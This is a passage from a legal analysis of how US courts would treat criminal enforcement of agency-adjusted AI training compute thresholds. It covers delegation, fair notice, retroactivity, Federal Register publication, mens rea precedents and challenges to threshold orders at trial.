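The doctrine would be a serious obstacle if Congress never passed the example offence and the Commerce Department instead announced that an existing law lets it require licences for training above 10^25 operations. The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* argues that Congress created most federal agencies decades ago, so an agency that takes on AI may struggle to show clear authority for it.

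In the tariff case, Roberts gave weight to the fact that no President had used the emergency statute to impose tariffs in the half-century since it was enacted. He also pointed to the stakes, which the government itself put at trillions of dollars. A first-ever licence requirement for domestic AI training, based on a statute that doesn't mention it, would invite the same two criticisms.

Export law is the most likely candidate, since the government already uses it on AI. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) examines whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 clearly supports the controls on advanced chips, which affect hundreds of billions of dollars in trade. The Act is more specific than the emergency statute in the tariff case, and it requires several agencies to take part and to review the controls periodically. But it also lets the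 President restrict exports for "foreign policy" reasons, a very open-ended ground. Del Terzo thinks the government's position is stronger for chips with military uses than for civilian technology, since the President has some constitutional authority of his own in the military cases.

A domestic training licence would be harder to defend than those chip controls, because training a model need not involve exporting anything. Even the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models formally applied to foreigners. According to Lawfare, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to suspend access by any foreign national anywhere in the world and, by Anthropic's account, did not detail the security concern. In practice the order also ended domestic access, but Commerce did not use it to claim a power over training.

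The government would probably describe a training licence as a national security measure. That could win over Justice Kavanaugh, who would not apply the major questions doctrine to national security, and perhaps Justices Thomas and Alito, who joined his dissent in the tariff case. But Justice Kagan and two others rejected the government's reading of the emergency statute without using the doctrine, so an agency relying on vague statutory language could lose even before judges who dislike the doctrine. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad emergency and security powers invite abuse, but disagrees with his solution.

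Recent commentary on AI policy mostly favours writing a specific statute over stretching an existing one, for practical as well as constitutional reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, observes that a vetting system set up by Congress would at least come with public reasons, chances to appeal, and written limits on officials. It finds little or none of that in the White House's current process. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it was still unclear in October which models the administration's unpublished framework covers. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

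Some lawmakers are already proposing express powers for agencies. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". If the bill became law, the department would not have to look for that power in older statutes.

Congress could also give an agency a power that falls between an express one and an old general one. Suppose it copied the May 2024 text of California's SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and put an agency in charge of enforcement without saying who sets the equivalent number for later years. The agency might then publish 10^25. *Legal Considerations* compares this gap to a dispute over the phrase "small electric motors". The Energy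 Department decided that the phrase included motors of up to three horsepower, manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Since 2024, courts have decided for themselves what a statute means. A developer charged over a run of 2 × 10^25 operations could ask the judge to disregard the agency's number, and the prosecutor would have to prove from benchmark scores that the statute covered the run.

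## Fair notice when the threshold moves

Even if Congress validly delegated the power to change the threshold, a developer can object that a threshold order was unclear, was hard to find, or came too late to obey. US law has a separate protection against each: the rule against vagueness, the requirement to publish regulations, and the constitutional ban on ex post facto laws, which punish conduct that was lawful when it took place.

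The new number itself would be clear. The disputes would be about which operations count towards it, and from what date.

### Unclear counting rules

Courts tolerate a fair amount of imprecision in regulations backed by criminal penalties. One regulation required drivers carrying explosives and other dangerous cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The Supreme Court upheld it in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a decision it later discussed in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971). The word "knowingly" helped save the regulation because the government had to prove that the trucking company knew of a safer practicable route and deliberately took the dangerous one, or willfully neglected to find out whether there was a safer one.

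A compute threshold is much more precise than "so far as practicable", provided the developer knows what to count. Suppose the threshold is 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer uses 2.8 × 10^25 on a training run and 4 × 10^24 on having an older model write synthetic data for it. If generating the synthetic data counts, the total is 3.2 × 10^25 and the developer needed a licence; otherwise, it has done nothing wrong.

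If neither the statute nor the order settled the point, a judge would probably uphold the order, because its meaning is clear for anyone well above or below the threshold. The developer would do better to rely on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Liparota v. United States* (1985), partly because it helps ensure fair warning. Lenity would protect this developer, but also let everyone else leave synthetic data out until the agency fixed the order.

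The agency could prevent the dispute by publishing a counting rule with worked examples. But a change to the counting rule can have the same effect as a change to the threshold itself. If the agency began counting synthetic data after years of ignoring it, this developer would need a licence for a run that was previously exempt. The statute should therefore require the agency to follow the same procedure and give the same notice for either change.

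### An order issued on day 40

Suppose a developer plans an 80-day run at 10^24 operations a day, for a total of 8 × 10^25. That rate takes about 29,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The threshold is 10^26 when the run begins, so the developer doesn't need a licence. On day 40, when the run has used 4 × 10^25 operations, the agency lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^25 with immediate effect. Whether the developer commits a crime depends on how the law treats the first 40 days.

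| Rule for runs under way | When the run reaches the new threshold | Total compute by then | Retroactivity problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier operations count | At once, on day 40 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Only later operations count | Day 70 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Runs already begun are exempt | Never | 8 × 10^25 at the finish | No |

If operations performed before the threshold was lowered count toward it, a training run can exceed the new limit without the developer doing anything new. Convicting a developer who shut the cluster down as soon as the threshold changed would be plainly unconstitutional, since every operation was lawful when it was performed. The agency couldn't defend the conviction by arguing that the ban on retroactive punishment applies only to legislatures, because its power comes from Congress, which cannot delegate a power it doesn't have.

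The case is harder if the developer keeps training on day 41. The government would say that it was punishing only the new training, and that the earlier operations were just a background fact. Herman Gundy's duty to register also depended on a sex offence conviction that came before the Attorney General's rule, but his crime was failing to register afterwards. The developer would reply that one day's training is nowhere near 3 × 10^25 operations, so the conviction must really be for the first 40 days. The government probably has the better argument if the developer had a reasonable time to stop, which an order with immediate effect doesn't allow.

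Stopping would also be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, the developer has already spent about $56 million and would pay about $1.4 million for each day the chips sat idle while it waited for a licence.

Counting only later operations removes the retroactivity problem, because the developer would have to perform more than 3 × 10^25 operations after the order to commit the crime. But a developer who had used 9.9 × 10^25 operations when the order took effect could add almost 3 × 10^25 more, for a total of nearly 1.3 × 10^26, which would have been a crime before the order. To prevent this, a statute using this rule should keep the old threshold in force for the run as a whole.

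Exempting training runs that have already begun is the most generous rule for developers and the easiest to abuse. A company could start a small run the day before the order and keep adding data to it for a year. It could also describe later fine-tuning as part of the original run.

A limited exemption in the statute could deal with this. It would cover a run only if the developer had already told the agency the planned total and finishing date, and it would last four months, since the biggest runs usually take two to four. The old threshold would still apply to the whole run. If the run outlasted the exemption, only operations after the exemption ended would count towards the new threshold. The developer in the example could finish on day 80 as planned, but a company that wanted to keep the same run going indefinitely would soon need a licence.

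If the agency has evidence that a particular run is about to produce a catastrophic model, four months may be too long to wait. An emergency order like the one in the FRONTIER Act would work better, because the government serves it on the developer by name, so the developer knows it applies.

### Delay and the rush to train

Delaying the effective date of a threshold order gives developers time to change their plans, but also time to train the models that the order is meant to cover. Suppose a developer with the same cluster starts a new run on the day the agency publishes the order. With a 30-day delay, the run will have used 3 × 10^25 operations, exactly the new threshold, when the order takes effect. With the 180-day delay that the FRONTIER Act would require, the developer could finish a run just short of 10^26 operations in 100 days and complete most of another before the order takes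 effect.

Even 30 days' notice would give the richest companies time to finish a run of the old maximum size before the order took effect. A cluster the size of xAI's in Memphis could perform 10^26 operations, the old maximum, in 29 days.

The rush could start before the final order, because an agency normally publishes its proposal first and takes comments. Developers would then have a reason to train early and perhaps to cut short their safety testing. Under Draft B from the previous section, the agency can lower the threshold only after finding that models below it are dangerous, so the rush could produce more of the models that worried the agency.

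Congress could weaken this incentive by making the proposal date the cutoff for the exemption. Developers whose runs began earlier would get their four months. Anyone who started later would have seen the proposed number and could plan a smaller run or apply for a licence. The proposal itself wouldn't make anything a crime, so this cutoff wouldn't be retroactive. But if the final number is lower than the proposed one, the statute should also exempt runs between the two figures that began before the final order, because their developers had no warning.

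New runs could then come under the order after a short delay, such as the 30 days' notice used in temporary drug scheduling. Some developers would still finish their runs before the order took effect, and lawmakers would have to accept that. The only way to stop them is to make the order effective at once, which would surprise developers who hadn't followed the proposal.

### What publication in the Federal Register achieves

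Congress created the Federal Register in 1935, partly because of the hot oil case. *Federal Register Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, recounts that the Attorney General had to admit to the Supreme Court that the regulation behind the prosecution no longer existed. An executive order had accidentally revoked it, and people had overlooked the change for more than a year. There was no central place to look up such orders.

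The U.S. Code's *Filing document as constructive notice* (2023) sets the modern rule. Once an agency files an order with the Office of the Federal Register and the office makes a copy available for public inspection, the law generally treats everyone affected as having notice of it. Lawyers call this constructive notice, and it applies whether or not anyone reads the order. Before that point, the order is valid only against people who actually know about it.

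Publication in the Register also creates four presumptions that help a prosecutor. The court will assume that the agency properly issued the order, that the office filed it and opened it to inspection at the stated time, that the printed copy is accurate, and that the agency met the other requirements for publishing it. A defendant can rebut any of these with evidence and can also challenge the order in other ways.

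Constructive notice can be harsh. In the spring of 1945, Idaho wheat farmers applied to a government corporation for crop insurance. They told the local committee acting as its agent that they were replanting 400 of their 460 acres, and the committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable. But a regulation published in the Federal Register that February excluded replanted wheat, and when drought destroyed most of the crop in July, the corporation refused to pay. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the regulation bound the farmers "regardless of actual knowledge". Justice Jackson dissented, calling it absurd to assume that farmers read the Register, because one who tried to keep up with it "would never get time to plant any crops".

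Jackson's objection has less force for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, because such a company can pay someone to read the Register every morning. The committee's mistake is more worrying, because an official might similarly tell a developer over the phone that synthetic data doesn't count when it does count under the published order. *Merrill* was about an insurance claim, and a court would probably be more reluctant to send someone to prison for following official advice. A statute could settle the matter by letting developers ask for a written ruling on a planned run and rely on it at trial.

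An agency can also publish a rule without publishing everything in it, by adopting a technical standard that a private organisation has written. This is called incorporation by reference, and ACUS mentions conservative estimates that federal regulations contain about 9,500 of these standards. People who want to read one in full may have to visit a government office or pay a sizable fee. The standard only has to be "reasonably available", a term Congress didn't define. An agency might well want to adopt an industry standard for counting operations, and it legally could if the standard met that test. But developers shouldn't have to buy a document to find out what could send them to prison, so Congress should require the agency to print the counting rule in the order.

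### The ricin prosecution

A government can publish its rule properly and still lose a prosecution because the statute refers to the wrong page. This happened in Georgia in the case against William Christopher Gibbs.

On February 2, 2017, a hospital in Fannin County reported that a man named Gibbs had tried to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and had got it on himself. Officers found a bottle in his car containing a substance that tested positive for ricin. A grand jury charged him with possessing a "select agent" without registering, a crime that carried up to five years in prison. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that later fixed the law, *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019), gives these facts and explains what went wrong.

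Congress had created the crime, and the health department, HHS, kept the list of select agents, much as an agency would keep the number in the example offence. The statute identified the list by its location in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules, and the location kept changing:

- In 2001, Congress referred to one section of part 72.
- In 2002, it changed the reference to an appendix to part 72.
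- In 2004, it changed the reference again, to sections 73.4 and 73.5.
- In March 2005, three months after that last change, HHS reorganized its rules and moved the list that included ricin to section 73.3.

After that, section 73.4 listed only agents that threaten both people and agriculture, section 73.5 contained exemptions, and neither mentioned ricin. Gibbs's lawyers noticed, and Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge on September 21, 2018. The Associated Press' *Judge rules North Georgia man's ricin possession didn't break law* (2018) reports that Gibbs had been in jail for 20 months by then. Prosecutors blamed "a technical error" by Congress.

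emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism* (2018) quotes the judge's order at length. The statute said what "select agent" *means*, and Judge Story followed earlier decisions holding that a definition worded that way excludes anything it leaves out. He noted that possessing ricin for use as a weapon was still a crime under a different section, but prosecutors hadn't charged Gibbs under it. He also suggested that Congress might have left ricin out on purpose, since it hadn't corrected the reference in 14 years.

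The blog found that suggestion infuriating, and it is hard to believe, because the renumbering had removed every agent on the HHS-only list from this crime, including smallpox. But Story didn't need to guess at Congress's motives. A defendant who looked up the two sections named in the statute wouldn't have found ricin in either, and a judge can't add a third section to a criminal law just because Congress probably meant to include it. Story wrote that citizens should have "fair and clear warning" of what they can be punished for, in a passage that Representative Karen Bass read to the House (Congressional Record, 2019).

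Congress then fixed the law without much opposition. The Senate took up the bill on May 16, 2019 (Congressional Record, 2019), and passed it by unanimous consent. The House passed it on July 10. It became law on July 25, according to Countable's *Should Possession of Toxins Like Ricin Be a Crime?* (2019), ten months after the dismissal and more than 14 years after the renumbering. The statute now refers to the whole of part 73, so HHS can move the list within that part without changing the crime.

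Prosecutors couldn't use the repaired law to charge Gibbs for what he had done in 2017. Georgia's legislature also added ricin to the state's list of banned substances after his arrest, but FindLaw reports that he could not be charged under the new law ex post facto.

Congress could easily make the same mistake with a compute threshold. If it banned training above "the number in section 900.3" and the agency later moved that number to section 900.5, a developer could argue that the crime no longer had a threshold. Congress could avoid this by referring to the number most recently published under the statute, wherever the agency prints it. It should also provide that 10^26 applies if there is no valid order, so that a failed order would restore the crime's original scope rather than abolish the crime.

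### What a defendant must know

Suppose the developer with the 8 × 10^25 run has never heard of the order. Its engineers know how much compute they are using, but everyone at the company thinks the threshold is still 10^26. A changing threshold makes this kind of mistake likely, and the Supreme Court's decisions support different answers on whether it is a defence.

*International Minerals* supports the prosecution. The company shipped sulfuric acid and another acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a regulation required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation". The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the company had to know what it was shipping but didn't have to know about the regulation. Ignorance of the law is no defense, and the Court applied that principle to published regulations as well as statutes. On this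 view, the developer is guilty because it knew its run would use 8 × 10^25 operations.

Justice Stewart's dissent reads the words better, since it is hard to knowingly violate a regulation you have never heard of. In 1960 the Senate had voted to require only that a shipper know that the government had safety regulations for dangerous goods. The House refused and put "knowingly" back, fearing that almost anyone who broke the rules would be convicted under the Senate's version. Stewart accused the majority of giving the government the weaker requirement that Congress had rejected.

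The Court's reasoning depended on the danger of the goods. People who deal in acid, drugs or hand grenades should expect regulation, so the law can presume they know about it. The Court thought that convicting someone over pencils, dental floss or paper clips without proof of a guilty state of mind on every element might violate due process.

*Liparota* helps the developer. Frank Liparota bought food stamps from an undercover agent for much less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired food stamps in a way that the law or regulations didn't authorize. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unauthorized, though not that he knew the specific regulation. The Court said a food stamp "can hardly be compared to a hand grenade", and that without this requirement the law could make criminals of people who had done nothing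 obviously wrong, such as a shopper who unknowingly used food stamps at a store that overcharged.

A footnote in *Liparota* discusses a crime worded almost like the example offence, committed by anyone who "knowingly sells a security without a permit". The Court observed that grammar alone doesn't show whether "knowingly" covers only the sale, or also the fact that the thing sold is a security, or the missing permit as well. Justice White, dissenting, thought that even under the broadest reading, a seller who knew he had no permit would be guilty if he didn't know that he needed one. On White's view, the developer in the example would be guilty too, because it knew that it had no licence.

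*McFadden v. United States* (2015) is the closest precedent for a crime whose scope an agency can change. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like cocaine's, and said he hadn't known the law controlled them as analogues of scheduled drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could prove knowledge by showing either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew what the substance was, even if he didn't know the law controlled it.

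For the example offence, the first kind of proof would cover an executive who heard from the company's lawyers that the run needed a licence but never learned the total. The second would cover the engineers, who knew the total but not the new threshold.

Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with the second route. He thought "controlled" was an element of the crime, so a seller who didn't know a drug was controlled should have a defence, as Liparota did. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, is controlled (hydrocodone is). He also said the majority's remarks on this route weren't necessary to its decision and shouldn't bind later courts. His objection is stronger for compute than for drugs, because nothing about a run of 8 × 10^25 operations suggests that it is legal in March and illegal in April.

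The developer has little constitutional protection here. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had lived in Los Angeles for over seven years without obeying a city ordinance that required felons to register. The Court held, by five votes to four, that due process required proof that she knew or probably knew of the duty. Her conduct was "wholly passive", and nothing about living in the city would have prompted her to ask whether she had to register.

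The Court contrasted the ordinance in *Lambert* with licensing laws for business activities, and training a large model is a business activity. Like Lambert, the developer could break the law on day 40 simply by carrying on as before. But running 29,000 chips is hardly passive, and a company of that size has good reason to check the rules. Justice Frankfurter predicted in dissent that *Lambert* would prove "an isolated deviation" from other decisions.

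The prosecutor almost certainly wouldn't have to prove that the developer knew the number in the order, unless Congress required that in the statute. The prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew roughly how much compute it was using, or at least that the run was over the limit. Whether the developer must also know that it needed a licence is unsettled. At 10^26 operations, a court could reasonably presume that the developer knew it needed one, because the few companies involved follow AI regulation closely. That presumption weakens as the threshold falls. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, and a hospital research team that paid for one would be more like the shipper Stewart worried about, who might send one regulated package in a lifetime.

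Congress can avoid this by specifying the required state of mind. It could require proof that the defendant knew the run needed a licence, or had received the order directly from the agency. The agency could email every new order to developers and cloud companies, which would make knowledge easy to prove against the largest firms. The requirement would let off some people who did not know of a change, but it would weaken enforcement little. *Liparota* also allows circumstantial proof of knowledge. The prosecution there pointed to the steep discounts and a back-room deal. Splitting one run into two just after an order came out would be similar evidence against a developer.

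### Honest errors in estimating compute

A developer who miscounts a run's compute has a better defense than one who doesn't know about an order changing the threshold. The Court wrote in *International Minerals* that someone who shipped acid believing in good faith that it was distilled water would not be guilty. The same should be true of a developer who miscounts and honestly believes that a run is below the threshold.

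Such mistakes can easily happen. Suppose the threshold is 3 × 10^25 operations and a developer plans to use the same cluster for 28 days at 40% utilisation, for a total of 2.8 × 10^25. Its engineers fix a bottleneck on the first day and utilisation rises to 45%, which brings the 28-day total to 3.15 × 10^25. If nobody updated the estimate, the developer didn't knowingly exceed the threshold. But if an engineer worked out the new total on day 20 and the company carried on, a jury could find that it knew.

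The defence doesn't cover developers who avoid finding out. In *Boyce*, the trucking company could be guilty if it willfully neglected its duty to look for a safer route. A developer that switched off its usage logs when its total compute approached 3 × 10^25 would face a similar argument, especially if the statute required it to keep records.

Mistakes about the counting rule are riskier for a developer than mistakes in arithmetic. The developer who used 2.8 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^24 for synthetic data might know both figures exactly but believe that the second didn't count. If the order clearly included synthetic data, that is a mistake of law, which is no defence under *International Minerals*. *Liparota* might excuse it if a court read "knowingly" to cover the need for a licence. This developer could therefore be convicted while another with the same total is acquitted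 because it misread a log.

A statute could protect both developers without excusing careless ones. Congress could require developers to keep a running count of the compute they use, by the published method, and to notify the agency when the count reached 80% of the threshold. A developer that did this in good faith, and stopped promptly if it found an error, would commit no crime. At a threshold of 3 × 10^25, the cluster in the example would reach 80% after 24 days, which would give the developer six more days to check its figures before the run reached the threshold.

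## Contesting the threshold at trial

Suppose an agency has lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations and a prosecutor charges a developer over a run of 2 × 10^25. The developer knew about the order and counted its operations correctly, so arguing that it lacked notice won't help. It can still argue that the order is unlawful. If a court agrees, the threshold was never lowered to 10^25 and the run may not have been a crime.

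A defendant could argue that the agency lacked the power to issue the order, perhaps because the statute let it change a number but the agency restricted a type of chip instead. The defendant could also argue that the agency skipped a required step, such as publishing the proposal 30 days ahead, or that the evidence doesn't support its findings. Defendants in the MDMA cases won on the first two grounds. The Toubys never disputed the findings, as the Department of Justice pointed out in its brief, so the Supreme Court had no reason to decide how closely a criminal court should examine an agency's evidence.

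### When Congress limits court review

A criminal court will normally hear these arguments. The Ninth Circuit treated that as the ordinary rule in 1988, when defendants challenged the DEA's order on MDMA. The question is harder when Congress tries to restrict review. Congress barred direct review of temporary scheduling orders, but defendants could still challenge an order at trial. In *Touby*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought this was enough to keep the Attorney General within Congress's instructions. It didn't decide whether Congress could have barred challenges at trial too.

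Justice Marshall thought Congress could not take away a defendant's chance to challenge the order. In a concurrence that Justice Blackmun joined, he called that chance a "constitutional necessity" when criminal law enforces an agency's standards, because court review keeps delegated power within its limits and criminal laws severely affect liberty. He said explicitly that a defendant must be able to challenge the order's substance, which would presumably include the findings. But only two Justices took this view, and Marshall didn't explain how it fitted with the wartime price control case.

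In the Supreme Court case *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the beef sellers offered to prove that the maximum prices would force any wholesaler to sell at a loss. The trial judge refused to hear the evidence. Congress had given sellers 60 days to protest to the Price Administrator, whose decision they could challenge in a special Emergency Court of Appeals and then in the Supreme Court. No other court could "consider the validity" of a price regulation. The defendants had never protested, and the 60 days had run out by the time a grand jury indicted them.

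The Court upheld the convictions. It held that the Constitution allowed Congress to have one tribunal decide whether a regulation was valid and another decide guilt, provided that people had an adequate chance to be heard. It relied partly on the wartime emergency, since inflation could do irreparable harm while 85 district courts reached different answers. It left open, among other questions, whether the government could convict a seller who was still pursuing a protest, and it indicated that someone who had never had a chance to protest could raise that on appeal.

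Congress used a similar arrangement in the Clean Air Act, and the Supreme Court's *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978) shows how a defendant can get around part of it. Adamo allegedly ignored an EPA rule on handling asbestos while demolishing a building in Detroit. The EPA had labelled the rule an "emission standard". The Act required anyone challenging an emission standard to petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 30 days, and barred them from challenging it in a later prosecution.

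Adamo argued that the rule wasn't an emission standard, because it told demolition crews how to work and set no limit on how much asbestos could escape. The Court agreed and approved the dismissal of the indictment. It reasoned that Congress had reserved its harshest treatment for emission standards, and the EPA couldn't turn a rule into one just by using the name, "after the manner of Humpty Dumpty". But the trial judge could consider only whether the rule was, on its face, the kind of emission standard Congress had in mind, not whether the EPA had followed the right procedure or had enough evidence.

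Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought Congress had forbidden even this review. He had a point, because asking whether an agency has issued the right kind of rule is a way of asking whether it exceeded its power. The threat of prison clearly influenced the majority. According to ELR's *United States v. Ethyl Corp*, an appeals court later distinguished *Adamo* partly because criminal prosecutions are more severe.

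If Congress put the same bar on challenges at trial in a compute statute, a developer charged under an order about chip types could still argue, under *Adamo*, that the order did not set a compute threshold. *Adamo* would not help a developer who objected only that 10^25 operations was the wrong number, because an order setting that number is clearly a compute threshold.

In 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to read a statute as barring challenges to an agency's interpretation at trial. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.*, a chiropractic practice had sued over unwanted fax advertisements, and during the case the FCC ruled that the law didn't cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge felt bound by that ruling, which left the practice with a claim for 12 faxes and $6,000. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that a court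 hearing an enforcement case can decide for itself whether the agency has misread the law, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The case was civil, but the majority drew this rule from a statute that also covers criminal proceedings.

The majority distinguished *Yakus* because the wartime Act expressly barred other courts from considering validity, whereas the law governing FCC orders gave appeals courts only "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of those orders. It also suggested that an express bar might violate due process, especially for a company that didn't exist when the agency acted. An AI start-up could be in that position if it were founded a year after a threshold order and then prosecuted under it. Congress could probably hold an established developer to a 60-day deadline, since *Yakus* is still good law, but it is much less certain that Congress could hold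 the start-up to the same deadline.

Federal law generally lets a developer challenge a rule before anyone enforces it, and most developers would prefer that to breaking the rule and risking prison to find out whether it is valid. But *McLaughlin* notes that a company that sues early and loses may be unable to reopen the question at its own trial.

### What the judge and the jury decide

The judge would decide whether the order is valid, usually on a motion to dismiss before trial, and the jury would decide whether the developer violated the order.

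| Question | Who decides | Weight given to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency have the power to issue the order? | Judge | Respect, but the judge need not agree |
| Did it follow the required steps? | Judge | Courts presume proper publication unless the defendant rebuts it |
| Does the evidence support the number? | Judge | A great deal |
| What does "training compute" include? | Judge | Respect; more if Congress let the agency write the counting rule |
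| Did the run exceed the number, and did the developer know? | Jury | None; the prosecutor must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt |

A developer might object that the number is part of the crime, so the jury should decide whether it is justified. The defendants in *Yakus* also relied on the right to a jury, but the Supreme Court held that this right was satisfied because a jury had decided whether they willfully disobeyed the regulation. The developer's lawyer therefore probably couldn't ask jurors to acquit on the ground that the 10^25 threshold was too low.

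### Legal meaning and scientific judgment

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. But they must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. The developer therefore wants the court to treat the dispute as a question of law rather than of science, where deference to the agency would help the prosecutor.

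If the statute uses the term "training compute", whether it includes compute used to generate synthetic data is a legal question. The agency may have good technical reasons for counting it, which a judge should consider but can still reject. Congress can change this by expressly letting the agency write the counting rule. The judge would then ask whether the rule stays within the authority Congress gave the agency and whether the agency had sensible reasons for it.

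The yearly efficiency factor g is a scientific estimate. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference* quotes the Supreme Court's instruction that judges be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes "predictive or scientific judgments". The instruction comes from a 2025 civil case about the environmental review of a railway. In a criminal case, a judge who shared Marshall's concerns might look harder at the evidence, but would still have little basis for choosing between two competent estimates of g.

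A third kind of dispute concerns the agency's reading of its own order. Suppose the order counts "all operations used in training" and the agency later says in guidance that this includes abandoned experiments. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court let judges defer to such readings, but only when the regulation is still unclear after they have tried to interpret it themselves.

The Court is now considering a related question in *Beaird v. United States*. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Gorsuch Seems Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026) reports that in 2022 Dallas police saw Kendrick Beaird, who had earlier felony convictions, point a gun at someone. He pleaded guilty to possessing it illegally and received six years. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine". The Sentencing Commission, which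 writes the guidelines, says in its commentary that this means a magazine holding more than 15 rounds. Beaird's held 17, which he says is an ordinary size.

*Stinson v. United States* (1993) required judges to follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that appeals courts disagree about whether that rule survived *Kisor*. The United States (2026) argued that *Stinson*, read in light of *Kisor*, still often requires deference to the commentary. The National Association of Federal Defenders (2026) asked the Court to reject *Stinson*.

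At the argument in October 2026, Justice Gorsuch warned that deferring to the Commission would leave a "pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*, because other agencies would ask for the same treatment. Most of his colleagues seemed unconvinced. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the Commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives advice that judges can reject. Justice Alito doubted that judges could decide what counts as "large" without some deference to the Commission's policy choice. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that some Justices also wondered whether thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences. The Court had not decided the case by early December.

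Even a clear win for the government might not help an agency that sets compute thresholds. On Roberts's reasoning, the Commission is special because it sits within the courts and its guidelines don't bind anyone. The Commerce Department is part of the executive branch, and its reading of a threshold order could decide whether a developer is guilty at all. A win for Beaird would matter more because it would give developers another reason to ask judges to ignore guidance the agency issued after its order.

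Developers could also ask for the benefit of the doubt under the rule of lenity, which the Supreme Court used in *Adamo* when it was unsure what Congress had meant by "emission standard". Beaird and his supporters argue that lenity is a reason not to defer to an agency, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright*. The argument is natural, since a court can't resolve an unclear rule in favor of both the agency and the defendant. But judges generally turn to lenity only after other methods of interpretation have failed, and it applies to unclear words, so it doesn't require a court to adopt the estimate of g that favors the developer.

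### An efficiency estimate three times too high

Draft B, the clause modelled on temporary drug scheduling, doesn't mention court review, so under *McLaughlin* a developer could challenge an order's legality at trial. Suppose tests show that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can disable a power grid. The Secretary wants the order to last a year and estimates that g is 9. On that estimate, developers will be able to build an equally capable model with 10^25 operations by the end of the year, so the Secretary sets the threshold there. The developer with the 2 × 10^25 run argues that g was 3. If so, the threshold would have been 3 × 10^25, and the run would have been legal.

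Showing that the estimate was wrong probably wouldn't be enough. Both 3 and 9 are within the range of published estimates. If the Secretary considered the lower estimates and gave a sensible reason for preferring 9, a judge would very likely uphold the order. Judges also normally assess a rule on the evidence the agency had when it acted, so a study published six months later wouldn't help the developer much. A company with better data should submit it during the 30 days before the order.

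The developer's chances improve if the Secretary made a mistake that no expert would defend. For example, the Secretary's main source might have reported a ninefold gain over two years, which is a g of 3, but the Secretary read it as a yearly gain, so the evidence contradicts the finding. The developer could also win if the Secretary ignored a comment pointing out the error, because Draft B requires the Secretary to consider the measured rate of improvement.

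A cleverer defence would not depend on g. Draft B lets the Secretary act on a finding that a model trained with fewer operations "can" do one of the listed things. The developer could argue that "can" means with today's methods, so the Secretary had no power to lower the threshold in anticipation of next year's methods. On that reading, the threshold should have been just under 9 × 10^25 operations. The judge would owe the Secretary no deference on this argument because it concerns the meaning of the statute.

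The prosecutor would reply that Congress wouldn't have told the Secretary to consider the rate of improvement if the Secretary couldn't account for future improvement in an order. The developer could answer that the Secretary can also use the rate to estimate what today's methods can do if the tested model is a year old. Both readings are plausible, and a court might well adopt the developer's under the rule of lenity.

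If the order is invalid, the judge can't replace 10^25 with 3 × 10^25, because setting the number is the Secretary's job. If the statute restores 10^26 whenever there is no valid order, the judge would dismiss the charge. A developer with an 8 × 10^25 run could use the same argument, even though that is well above 3 × 10^25. The government might say that the error made no difference, but a court would be reluctant to convict someone of exceeding a number that nobody had published. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 would still be a crime under the original 10^26 threshold.

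The dismissal wouldn't cancel the order for everyone. The Supreme Court explained in *McLaughlin* that a trial court in an enforcement case decides only the liability of the party before it. Another judge could uphold the same order, so 10^25 might be the limit in Tennessee but not in California. The majority in *McLaughlin* wasn't troubled by such conflicts because the Supreme Court can resolve them, but that can take years. The Secretary would do better to issue a corrected order, which could take effect after 30 days but couldn't make the developer's earlier run a crime.

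## Statutory designs that limit the agency's choice

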